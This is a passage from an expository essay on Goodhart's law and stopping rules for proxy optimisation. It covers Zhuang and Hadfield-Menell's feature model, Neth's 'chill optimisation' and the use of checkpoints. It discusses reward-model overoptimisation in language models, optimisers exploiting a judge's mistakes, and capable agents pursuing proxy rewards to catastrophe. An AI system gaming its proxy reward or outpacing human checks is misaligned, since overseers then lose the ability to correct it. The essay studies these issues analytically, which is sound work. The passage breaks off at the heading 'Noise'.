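# Stopping rules for optimising a proxy objective when true utility falls

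## Proxies, true utility and why a fixed proxy can turn harmful

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of something they care about but cannot measure well. Governments try to raise GDP because they want to improve welfare, and universities count citations because they want good research. Optimising a proxy often helps at first, but later the proxy can keep rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

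True utility is how good a state of the world is, counting everything that matters. Proxy failure is a fall in true utility while someone is still pushing the proxy up. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, takes the second term from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), whose *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* follows the pattern through neuroscience, economics and ecology. One remedy is to stop when true utility begins to fall and then look for a better proxy. Neth calls a rule of this sort "chill optimization". Other procedures fix the stopping point beforehand or replace the proxy step by step. How much any of these can achieve depends on how a proxy fails when nobody intervenes.

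American primary schools are an everyday example. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade three to grade eight. Schools that missed their benchmarks faced sanctions, as CBS News reported in *Schools Boost Focus On Math And Reading*. School time is limited, and many districts shifted it towards the tested subjects. The National Association of Elementary School Principals' *NCLB Changes Curriculum and Instruction* cites a survey in which 62 per cent of districts had given more elementary-school time to tested subjects since the law, and 44 per cent had cut time for science, social studies, art and music, physical education, lunch or recess. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) looked more closely at districts that had both added time for English or maths and cut it elsewhere.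 It found that 72 per cent of them had taken at least 75 minutes a week from the other subjects together, and 53 per cent had taken at least that much from social studies alone.

These figures measure class time and do not settle whether children ended up worse educated, since better reading may be worth some lost science. The law also did not start the trend. Education Week's *Curriculum Explainer* (2024) reports that time for science and social studies has been shrinking since the 1990s, and quotes a researcher who dates the sharp acceleration to the early 2000s, when federal money came to depend on the tests. Still, the case has all the features that matter for what follows: several things of value, a measure that covers two of them, and limited hours shared between measured and unmeasured subjects.

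### The feature model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model from these parts. They had in mind a human designer who gives a robot an incomplete objective, but the mathematics does not depend on robots, and Neth applies it to proxies of any kind.

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of n real numbers, s_1 to s_n. Each number is a feature, an aspect of the state that affects how good things are (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write "attribute"). In the school case, the features might include how well pupils read and how much science they know. True utility u is a function of all n features. The proxy û is a function of only some of them, and the rest are called the unmentioned features. Both functions are continuous and strictly increase in every feature they depend on, so more of a feature is always better if nothing else changes.

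A cost function c, also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, represents the limits on resources. A state s is feasible if c(s) ≤ 0 and every feature i is at or above its lower bound b_i. An optimisation sequence is a series of feasible states that starts at the status quo s_0 and along which proxy utility approaches its maximum over all feasible states. The model does not otherwise restrict the sequence.

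Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Theorem 1 that if such a sequence converges to a state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose the sequence converges to a state s in which some unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves proxy utility unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, but reduces the cost, because c strictly increases in every feature. Since c is continuous, the freed resources cover a small enough increase δ in some feature j that the proxy does mention. The new state is feasible and has higher proxy utility than s, so s did not maximise the proxy and the sequence could not have converged to it.

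The argument relies on the proxy increasing in its own features, but not on the corresponding fact about true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers proxies that matter only as a sign of something else. For example, suppose true utility is x alone and the proxy is y alone, chosen because x and y have been correlated in the past. The theorem still applies, and maximising y drives x to its minimum.

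The theorem describes where a sequence ends up, but not how fast it gets there or what happens on the way. It also does not show that the end state is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and remark that the end state may not even be suboptimal. If the features the proxy omits hardly matter, reducing them to their minimum may well be the best thing to do.

### A two-feature example

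Neth gives a simple example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is their sum, u = x + y. Neither feature can go below 0, and a state is feasible when 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before.

The best feasible state divides the resources evenly, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and u is about 6.64. Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. Fully optimising x drives y to 0, as the theorem implies. Since 2^0 = 1, that leaves 19 units of resource for x, so x and u both end near 4.25.

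The optimiser's route matters as much as its end state. Consider an optimiser that starts at (3, 3), where u = 6 and 4 of the 20 units are idle, and lowers y only when it must. It first uses the idle units to raise x to about 3.58 while y stays at 3, which raises true utility to 6.58. The state is then on the frontier, the set of feasible states in which no resources are left over and one feature can rise only if another falls. From there, equal gains in x require increasingly large drops in y. When the state first reaches the frontier, a small gain in x lowers y by 1.5 times as much. This ratio rises to 4 at (4, 2) and 19 at the corner. True utility is back at 6 at (4, 2), and it falls by another 1.75 as x rises from 4 to 4.25.

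If the same optimiser starts at (2, 2) instead, it has far more slack. It can raise x to 4 before it has to lower y, and true utility rises from 4 to 6. It then moves along the same last stretch of frontier, and true utility falls to 4.25. Neth uses this start as a case in which proxy optimisation beats doing nothing. It does, by 0.25, but stopping when true utility reached 6 would have preserved another 1.75.

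Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a larger example, a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility grows for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a net loss. If no attribute can go below zero, true utility is highest when all four are at 5, for a total of 20. Fully optimising an evenly weighted proxy puts its two attributes at about 7.07 and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

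### Compactness and the guarantee of a loss

In the two-feature example, whether utility ends below its starting value depends on where the process starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition on u and c that would guarantee a loss. Neth calls their condition Compactness, and it requires that, for every number t, the set of states with c(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ t is compact. A set of points in ordinary n-dimensional space is compact if it contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. The definition ignores the lower bounds on features. Loosely, it means that moving far enough from a given state in any direction leads to states that either violate the constraint c(s) ≤ 0 or have utility below t.

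The two-feature example satisfies this condition. The resource limit keeps each feature below about 4.32, so if x + y is at least t, neither feature can be lower than t − 4.32, and the set is bounded. Neth also gives an example where the condition fails, with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y and the proxy y. Here x can be exchanged for y one to one without limit, and each unit of y adds twice as much true utility as a unit of x, so every exchange is an improvement. The set is therefore unbounded towards high y and low x. No proxy failure occurs here, since the state that maximises y also maximises true utility, wherever the lower bounds are.

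Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly", where u is the threshold t above, if true utility must end up at or below that threshold as the proxy approaches its maximum. Their main theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every threshold t, every proxy and every feature that proxy omits, there is some level such that optimisation is t-costly whenever the feature's lower bound is below that level.

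Compactness leads to losses because it guarantees that, for any t, some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states whose true utility is at least t. If the lower bound of a feature the proxy omits is low enough, that feature can be reduced a little further from this state. The reduction frees resources for a feature the proxy includes, which raises the proxy above its value at any feasible state with true utility of at least t. An optimisation sequence that approaches the proxy's maximum must therefore eventually reach states with true utility below t and stay among them.

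In the two-feature example, this means moving the floor under y. With the floor at 0, full optimisation of x ends with u at 4.25. If y could fall to −1, u would end at about 3.29, and if y could fall to −10, at about −5.7. Lowering y further adds almost nothing to the proxy. Even with no floor, x can never exceed 4.32, yet optimisation would give up any amount of beauty to gain the last hundredths of a unit.

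Neth has two objections to Compactness as an account of proxy failure. The first is that it predicts a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. Starting from (2, 2) with the floor at 0, Compactness holds, but proxy optimisation still ends with higher true utility than it started with. The second is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If u never goes below some number t, every feasible state has utility of at least t, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because lowering features keeps a state feasible. Yet proxy failure clearly does not require utility to be unbounded below. Suppose x + y in the example is replaced by the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states exactly as before, its best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still drives the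 process into the corner, but Compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is a further reason not to base an account of proxy failure on them.

The second objection seems decisive against Compactness as a general explanation. The first is milder, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include the condition on lower bounds in their theorem, so the objection doesn't make their result false. But the theorem shows how bad things could become if features could fall far enough, and someone deciding whether to keep optimising wants to know how far they can actually fall.

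### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements, both of which keep the lower bounds as given. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature unmentioned by the proxy is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, full proxy optimisation takes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so under this condition it cannot end in a best state.

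Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining, in which the features are parties who must divide a fixed budget and the proxy is a deal that only some of them negotiated. A fair settlement would hardly leave all the absent parties with nothing.

Failing to reach the best possible world matters less if the process still improves on the present one. Actual Balance is the stronger condition. It requires that some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in the status quo, and that the status quo is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, Actual Balance implies that a converging proxy optimisation eventually leaves true utility lower than it was at the start. Neth's example is a university department that raises its publication count. Slightly less significant papers may be acceptable if the department writes many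 more of them, but no number of papers will make up for minimal significance.

In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds from any start because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance depends on the start. Among feasible states with no beauty, the highest true utility is 4.25. The start (3, 3) has u = 6 and some beauty to lose, so Actual Balance holds and full optimisation must end in a loss of true utility. Actual Balance fails at the start (2, 2) because u = 4, which is less than 4.25. This start uses only 8 of the 20 units of resource, so even a lopsided use of the other 12 is an improvement.

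The two conditions also require less of true utility than Compactness does. Compactness is preserved only under a change of scale and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Actual Balance is preserved under any transformation that keeps the ranking of states, so it makes sense even to someone who thinks states can be better or worse but doubts that the differences can be quantified. Minimal Balance requires even less, because it depends only on which states are best.

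Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 establishes that the unmentioned features fall to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than what we have, so very little remains to prove. This is still useful, because it reduces a question about optimisation to one that people can sometimes judge without measuring u, which is whether they would accept the near-disappearance of a neglected feature in return for the most that the proxy could give them. Most parents would presumably refuse if the result were primary schools with no science teaching. Neth's own defence is more conservative. He argues that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, that there is usually some reason for the way things are, and that people who cannot measure everything that matters should hesitate before changing the world radically.

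### Proxy loss

Neth defines two measures of the loss from maximising a proxy, assuming at first that only one feasible state, s_p, maximises it. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus u(s_p), or what one gives up by maximising the proxy instead of true utility. Actual proxy loss is u(s_0) − u(s_p), or what one gives up by maximising the proxy instead of leaving things alone. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss.

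| Two-feature example, proxy x | Start (3, 3) | Start (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Highest true utility on the way, if y falls only when it must | 6.58 | 6 |
| True utility when the proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Finding out and maximising true utility takes effort, which is worthwhile as long as it reduces utility by less than the ideal proxy loss, here about 2.4 units. If several states maximise the proxy, Neth suggests calculating the loss for the worst case, using the state with the lowest true utility.

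Both quantities compare end points, so neither accounts for the peak in between. From (2, 2), the process passes through a state worth 6 and ends at one worth 4.25, but the actual loss is still negative, which could be misread as a reason to let the proxy run. Like Theorem 1, all these results describe the long run, and we cannot derive the timing of the peak from them without further assumptions about the route.

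### Would a complete list of features help?

The model deals with what Neth calls subset proxies, which leave out some features. A proxy can also be imperfect if it includes every feature but combines them too simply, for instance by giving them equal weight when they deserve unequal weights.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that strictly increase in every feature that true utility depends on and differ from it only in the rates at which they trade one feature for another. Optimising such a proxy does push the world to the frontier, but it can lead to any point there. They prove that, for bounded sets of feasible states, some proxy of this kind takes true utility down to a level η or lower if and only if some frontier point has a true utility of η or lower. In their example, a restaurant's automated manager is designed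 to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the restaurant may still end up with as many meals as possible and no satisfaction at all.

In Neth's example, a proxy that includes every feature does well if its weights are roughly correct. The proxy 2x + y, which counts happiness double, has its maximum near (3.74, 2.74), where true utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. The process goes all the way to the corner only if the weight on x is at least 19, and the result is then as bad as leaving beauty out. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, and they leave open how likely one is to arise in practice.

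### Can an optimiser pull the features apart?

A more basic objection is that the cost function in effect assumes the trade-off that the model is then used to derive. Because c increases in every feature, each improvement uses up resources that some other feature could have had. The model doesn't allow for an improvement that reduces the resources another one needs.

Many of the things people value tend to rise together, at least among the states that are easy to reach. Good health tends to bring higher earnings, and it would be hard to raise both in a town while its inhabitants became steadily more miserable. This is partly because people choose actions rather than setting features directly. The available actions are far less varied than the features, and each action changes many features at once. The more features a proxy includes, the harder it becomes to raise all of them while letting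 the rest collapse.

The two-feature example shows the effect of such a link if we add the condition that y can never fall below half of x, perhaps because happy people always make their surroundings a little more beautiful. Full optimisation of x now stops at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. True utility is therefore unchanged if we start from (3, 3) and rises by 2 if we start from (2, 2). The condition removes most of the ideal loss, which falls from 2.4 to about 0.64. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because y cannot be lowered on its own once it reaches half of x.

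Whether this disposes of the worry depends on how strong the optimiser is. A link between features holds over the states that people have seen, but may fail in the new states that a more capable optimiser reaches. Neth similarly notes that correlations may hold in ordinary conditions and vanish under optimisation pressure, and thinks Theorem 1 helps to explain why. On this account, wherever reducing the unmentioned feature frees resources for increasing the proxy, optimisation will eventually reduce it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that, for a sufficiently capable agent, maximising a proxy reward ends in catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information about the true reward went into specifying the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, even a modest amount of information allows a proxy that improves on the present state.

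The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does limit where the theorem is useful. Whether people can get one valued thing without another is a factual question that has to be checked case by case. A school timetable fits the model fairly well, because an hour of maths is mostly not an hour of science, though a reading lesson about volcanoes can teach some of both reading and science. The model is a poor guide to a town's health and happiness until someone finds a way to get one without the other.

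### Errors with heavy tails

A statistical model gives a similar result without using features or resources. It treats an option's proxy score as its true utility plus an error, and harder optimisation as choosing only among options that score above a higher threshold. Whether true utility peaks then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if true utility and error both follow a bell curve, and true utility varies more than the error, expected true utility keeps growing as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between proxy and true utility among the top options approaches zero. The paper calls this case benign. If the error has a heavy tail, a very high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from high true utility. In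 the paper's heavy-tailed example, where large errors also tend to go with low true utility, selection drives expected true utility to its minimum. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), kept the error independent of true utility and found that expected true utility first rises and then falls back to the average of options chosen without any selection.

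Evidence on which tails occur in practice comes mainly from reward models, which learn to approximate human judgement and are used to train language models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. They found few real cases in which a larger N made the chosen answers worse, all in coding tasks. Neither finding rules out that true utility peaks and then falls under stronger optimisation. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect affecting only the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on the results until N is around 1/δ, so a defect in the top thousandth will hardly show before about a thousand samples.

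## Stopping when things get worse, then building a new proxy

In the examples so far, true utility usually rises before it falls, so someone who notices the fall can stop the process long before it reaches the end states the theorems describe. Chill optimisation depends on this. Neth describes it in a single paragraph, which amounts to the following procedure.

The inputs are a starting state, some features that people can measure, a judge who can tell whether true utility is rising or falling, and a way to halt the optimiser.

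1. Build the best proxy available from the features that people can measure.
2. Raise that proxy, starting from the present state.
3. Check whether true utility is rising or falling. Unless it is falling, continue with step 2.
4. If true utility is falling, stop.
5. Try to build a better proxy. If someone finds one, return to step 2 and use it.
6. If nobody does, end the process and keep the present state.

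The last step is an addition to Neth's rule, as Neth says only to see whether a better proxy is possible and then repeat. A run can also end because the proxy reaches its maximum while true utility is still rising, in which case it makes sense to go straight to step 5. Neth compares the rule to the early stopping method that Karwowski and co-authors propose for reinforcement learning, which calculates the stopping point in advance from a bound on the proxy's error.

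The procedure does not define a "better" proxy. A useful standard is what Neth calls local validity, which a proxy has if raising it also raises true utility, at least in some neighbourhood of the present state. A stop shows that the old proxy no longer meets this standard, but not what should replace it. If the proxy left out only one feature, it is obvious which feature got worse, but if it left out fifty, the stop alone gives almost no information about which ones did. Most of the work in step 5 is finding that out, and the rule has no method for it.

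### What the judge has to know

The rule assumes we know only whether true utility is going up or down, not by how much. Neth describes this as an overall sense of things getting better or worse. In the school case, the judge would have to be right about whether the pupils' education is improving overall, but would not have to measure how much science ten-year-olds know or decide how many minutes of art are worth a point in reading.

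Since only the direction of change matters, the rule stops at the same places for any two utility functions that rank states the same way. It therefore works with the S-shaped version of the two-feature example, which Compactness excludes, and for someone who doubts that goodness comes in quantities. Optimal proxy change, by contrast, requires people to measure every feature that might enter the proxy and to know how sensitive true utility is to each one.

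This is still a strong assumption, because correctly ranking two states, all things considered, requires knowing a good deal about true utility. One might ask why we should not drop the proxy and follow the ranking instead.

One answer is that the ranking comes too late to guide the search. A judge may be able to tell that schools are worse than last year without knowing which timetable to try next. The proxy is used to choose what to try, and the judge can only veto the result. Overall judgements also take longer. Reading scores can inform hundreds of small decisions in a term, while a careful verdict on the whole of children's education in a district might be possible only once a year. And if an optimiser tried thousands of options and kept whichever the judge liked best, it would be optimising the judge's opinion, which is another proxy. Chill optimisation consults the judge less often,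 so it exploits the judge's mistakes less, though it can still exploit them. Noisy or late verdicts weaken all the guarantees below, which assume a judge who is always right.

### A run of the two-feature example

We return to the two-feature example, starting at (3, 3). Nobody can measure beauty, y, so the first proxy is happiness, x. We assume that the optimiser lowers y only when it must and that the judge watches continuously.

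As before, the optimiser first uses up the idle resources and reaches the frontier at about (3.585, 3), which raises true utility from 6 to about 6.585. From there, any increase in x lowers y by a larger amount. The judge sees true utility begin to fall, and the run stops.

If beauty still can't be measured and nobody can think of a stand-in for it, the process ends here. The best feasible state has a true utility of 6.644, so stopping here achieves about nine tenths of the gain available from the start. Maximising the same proxy would have lowered true utility to 4.25.

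Suppose someone finds a way to measure beauty after all, and y becomes the second proxy. From (3.585, 3), raising y by a small amount dy lowers x by only two thirds of dy, so true utility rises by a third of dy. This gain shrinks along the frontier and reaches zero where x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.322. Beyond that point, x would fall by more than y rises, so the rule stops the run at the best feasible state. Yet y is as bad a proxy as x if nobody intervenes, because maximising it leads to the opposite corner, where true utility is again 4.25.

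The second proxy can work even with the wrong weights. In a proxy of the form x + wy, w is the weight on beauty, and its correct value is 1. If w is above 1, the optimiser moves towards more beauty and would go past the best state, but the judge stops it there. Without a stop, a weight of 3 would end in a true utility of about 6.23. If w is between 2/3 and 1, the optimiser moves in the right direction but the proxy reaches its own maximum too early. At w = 0.8, that maximum is at about (3.47, 3.15), with a true utility of 6.626. If w is below 2/3, the proxy rewards still more happiness, true utility falls at once, and the second round achieves nothing. From this position, it is therefore safer to give the neglected feature too much weight than too little, because the stopping test can correct only for too much.

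The second round matters more when the first was more lopsided. From (2, 2), the rule stops at (4, 2), where true utility is 6. The best state is still 0.644 away, about eleven times as far as after the first stop from (3, 3), so measuring beauty would be worth some effort here.

### When true utility falls at once

Neth points out that the rule may not improve on the starting point, since true utility might fall immediately. For example, if the process starts at (3.585, 3), where there are no idle resources and already more happiness than beauty, any attempt to raise x further lowers true utility.

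It can also happen because the optimiser is wasteful. Suppose it starts from (3, 3) with x as the proxy, but removes two units of beauty for every unit of happiness it adds. By the time it reaches (3.5, 2), true utility has fallen from 6 to 5.5. This loss was unnecessary, because the state (3.5, 3) is also feasible and has the same happiness, with a true utility of 6.5. The wasteful route leaves about 4.7 units of resources idle, slightly more than the 4 units idle at the start. Similarly, a school might cancel its science lessons and use only some of the free hours for reading. Reading improves, so the proxy goes up even though the remaining hours are wasted. The judge sees true utility fall from the first moment, so the right response is to stop with nothing gained.

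Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an extreme case in which an optimiser raises one proxy feature at a rate ε and lowers one feature that the proxy omits at a rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, each hundredth of a unit gained on the proxy comes with a loss of 100 units elsewhere. However briefly the optimiser runs, a small enough ε makes the loss larger than the gain. Someone who knows nothing about the path the optimiser will take, and wants the best guaranteed result, should therefore switch it off at once and accept a gain of zero.

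To overcome this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the optimiser is efficient, meaning it lowers a feature the proxy omits only when doing so frees resources for the proxy. Formally, a feasible state s is efficiently reachable from s_0 unless some other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while staying at least as close to s_0 in every feature and strictly closer in one. The state (3.5, 2) fails this test because (3.5, 3) scores the same on the proxy and leaves beauty unchanged.

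Chill optimisation is guaranteed not to lower any feature while resources are idle, but only if the optimiser is efficient. If an efficient optimiser had lowered a feature, it could use idle resources to restore a little of it, which would bring the state closer to the start without reducing the proxy. Until the run reaches the frontier, it therefore raises true utility whichever features the proxy mentions, and the judge has no reason to stop it. The choice of proxy only starts to matter at the frontier. It is unclear how often real optimisers are efficient, since neglecting a feature takes little effort and the proxy doesn't reward maintaining the features it leaves out.

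An early fall can also be temporary, in which case stopping is a mistake. Suppose an optimiser starts at (2, 2), first lowers y to 1.5 while hardly changing x, and then raises x as far as it can. True utility dips from 4 to about 3.5 and then climbs to about 5.6. A judge who stops the run at the first decline forgoes a gain of 1.6. A school that replaces its reading scheme may similarly have a bad first term. When people train neural networks, the error they monitor often rises briefly before it falls again, so they commonly let training continue for a while and keep the best version so far. In chill optimisation, waiting like this would mean living with a real decline for longer without knowing whether utility will recover.

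### How far past the peak a run can go

Few judges can watch continuously. If they check at intervals, the state keeps changing between checks, and true utility may already be falling when they next look.

We can bound the resulting loss with three quantities. Let L be the most true utility can change per unit of distance the state moves, let v be the state's maximum speed, and let h be the time between checks. Suppose true utility has just passed its peak and keeps falling. The next check comes at most h later, and by then the state has moved at most v·h from the peak, so true utility has dropped by at most L·v·h.

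In the two-feature example, L is √2, or about 1.41, because true utility changes fastest when both features move together. If the state moves at 0.1 units a month and the judge checks once a quarter, the bound is 1.41 × 0.1 × 3, or about 0.42, a large part of the 0.585 that the first proxy gained from (3, 3). Monthly checks reduce the bound to 0.14. An efficient optimiser loses much less than the bound, because it is still gaining happiness as it gives up beauty. If the last check came just before the frontier, three more months of movement along it would lower true utility by about 0.11.

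The bound is useless without a speed limit, because the optimiser that lowers a feature at a rate of 1/ε can do any amount of damage between two checks if the feature has far enough to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell impose a speed limit for a similar reason. They show that an efficient optimiser improves true utility throughout an interval if the proxy is well chosen and remains reliable at every state within a distance of v·h. They interpret this as requiring that the robot not change the world too quickly relative to the time humans take to react.

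A judge who knows only the direction of true utility cannot calculate L, because L depends on the units of utility. Even without L, the judge can tell from the formula that if an optimiser becomes ten times faster, checks must be ten times as frequent to keep the worst overshoot the same.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Neth's rule stops the optimiser but does not undo what it has done since the peak. The loss from one round may be small, but small losses can add up over many rounds, even if every stop is prompt.

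Suppose the optimiser is wasteful as described above, giving up two units of the unmentioned feature for each unit of the proxy. It moves a distance of 0.3 between checks, and every round stops at the first check. People start with x as the proxy, then alternate between y and x, because each time the feature they neglected seems to be the problem. Every round lowers true utility by about 0.13. Starting from (3, 3), twenty rounds reduce both features to about 1.66 and true utility from 6 to about 3.3. People would presumably notice the pattern before the twentieth round, but every stop would have followed the rule. The claim that chill optimisation avoids proxy failure is therefore safe for a single run but too strong for a long series of runs.

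The remedy is to save a checkpoint, a state the process can return to. At each check, the judge compares the current state with the last checkpoint. If the current state is at least as good, it becomes the new checkpoint. If it is worse, people stop the optimiser, restore the checkpoint and look for a new proxy from there. In the series of wasteful rounds, true utility would then return to 6 after every round.

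This comparison differs slightly from knowing whether true utility is rising or falling at the moment of the check. At the first check after a peak, true utility may already be falling but still be higher than at the checkpoint, so the run continues for another interval. True utility can therefore fall by up to 1.5 times L·v·h from the peak before the return. After the return, the shortfall is at most half of L·v·h, because the peak is within h/2 of one end of the interval that contains it, and the run returns to the better of the two ends. With quarterly checks in the example, returning leaves a gap of at most 0.21.

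Returning is only possible if people can restore the earlier state. That is easy for a computer program with a saved copy and harder for a school that has dismissed its music teacher. Returning also does not compensate anyone for the time in between. True utility in the model depends only on the present state, so a year of poor schooling no longer affects it once the old timetable is back.

With checkpoints, the process can never end below its starting point, because true utility never falls from one checkpoint to the next. If there is a best feasible state, true utility can't exceed the utility of that state, so its values at the checkpoints converge to some value by the monotone convergence theorem. The improvement from each round must therefore eventually become negligible.

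True utility need not converge to its maximum. In the example where nobody can measure beauty, it goes from 6 to 6.585 and stays there. It can also fall short even if improvements never stop. If the first round adds 0.1 and every later round adds half as much as the one before, true utility keeps rising but never gets above 6.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin their proof of convergence with the same theorem, but they need a further argument to show that true utility reaches the maximum. They argue that at any state short of the best, their choice of features produces another definite gain. That argument doesn't apply to chill optimisation, because people may fail to find a better proxy when one exists. Whether chill optimisation reaches the maximum depends on what further conditions the rebuilding step meets.

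The theorem also doesn't imply that the process always settles in the same state, since the final state can depend on which features people can measure. Starting from (3, 3), the process ends at (3.585, 3) if only x is measurable and at (3, 3.585) if only y is. These two states happen to be equally good.

### Wilson's patches and Nguyen's heuristics

The idea of using a simplified tool until it fails and then replacing it is older than these models. Neth mentions that the philosophers Mark Wilson and C. Thi Nguyen discuss versions of it informally.

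Wilson's *Wandering Significance* (2006) is about how concepts work in practice, above all in physics and engineering. De Benedetto explains in *Taming conceptual wanderings* (2021) that Wilson thinks a full description of even a simple mechanical system would need more variables than anyone could measure or compute. Scientists therefore use a collection of simplified local theories, or "patches". Each patch has its own vocabulary and methods of reasoning, and applies only within certain boundaries.

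Hardness is one of Wilson's examples. Brandom writes in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* that squeezing is a suitable test for rubber, scratching for ceramics and striking for metals. The tests do not always agree, and for materials in between, the result can depend on which test one started from. Brandom also quotes Wilson's praise for splitting a task into patches "monitored along their boundaries". That would also be a fair description of chill optimisation, in which each proxy is good enough within some region and the judge watches for the edge of that region.

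The comparison is limited in two ways. Scratching one tile doesn't change what the next one is made of, but optimising a proxy changes the situation in which the proxy has to work. In the two-feature example, x is a good guide to true utility at (3, 3), but raising x brings the process to a point where x is no longer a good guide. An engineer can also usually see that a sample is ceramic before choosing a test, whereas the judge learns where this boundary lies only by crossing it.

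Nguyen's version is closer to step 5. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen argues that people cannot investigate everything, so they rely on heuristics, quick rules that work well enough in a given environment. Other people then exploit the gap between the rule and what it stands for. Taste was a reasonable guide to nutritious food until companies learned to make food that was delicious but had little nutritional value. Shoppers might respond by treating dryness or bitterness as signs of health, but companies can supply those too. If shoppers look for whole grains instead, manufacturers can add just enough to justify the label. People therefore need to use their mistakes as data for improving their rules, an ability Nguyen calls "error metabolism", a term borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

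The convergence argument no longer holds in this setting, because it relies on a checkpoint keeping its value, so that people can always return to something at least as good as what they had. If companies adapt to each new heuristic, going back to last year's rule doesn't bring back last year's results. Nguyen therefore expects an endless arms race. Stopping and rebuilding may still be the best response, but at best it lets people keep up with the companies.

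Nguyen also gives reasons to doubt that people will notice when a rule has failed. A clear metric makes people feel that they understand something, so they tend to stop inquiring. Some universities, for instance, define "student success" by a formula that combines graduation rates, graduation speed and later employment, which makes it easy to stop asking whether students are doing well. Those who profit from a bad rule may also hide the evidence against it, for example by teaching people to distrust any outsider who might point it out. People misled in either way could follow chill optimisation in good faith and never reach the step where they should stop.

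## Detecting that true utility is falling

Neth remarks that we cannot measure true utility directly, since otherwise we would have no reason to use a proxy, but then assumes that the judge can tell whether it is rising or falling. This looks like a contradiction. People who can tell that true utility is falling seem to have the very measurement they lacked when they chose a proxy, but unless they can tell, they will never know when to stop.

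### Cheap signals and expensive judgements

True utility can be far too expensive to optimise directly but still affordable to check, because an optimiser needs a signal at every step, while true utility can be measured at only a few checkpoints. Suppose a company trains a language model for 10,000 steps and scores 100 answers at each step. A reward model can produce the million scores automatically. Collecting 1,240 human ratings at each of ten checkpoints requires 12,400 ratings, about one for every 80 automatic scores.

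Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe collecting fresh human ratings periodically while training a language model and stopping when the ratings decline. They call this method simple but expensive. In their own experiments, they replaced the human ratings with an average of automatic measures of text quality, so the peaks they found are peaks in another proxy.

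Having the judge only compare two states also helps, because people are often unreliable at giving numbers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of language-model answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Some of that spread presumably comes from people using the scale differently, which matters less if the same person rates both states, since a strict rater will be strict with both.

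Neth raises, but doesn't solve, the problem that true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, such as a natural disaster. A side-by-side comparison also helps with this. If raters assess a saved copy of the old program and the current one in the same week, anything that affects both equally cancels out. A school cannot run last year's timetable alongside this year's, but a district can compare itself with a similar district that kept its old timetable. Where no such comparison is possible, the judge has to rely on memory and guess at the cause.

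### Noise

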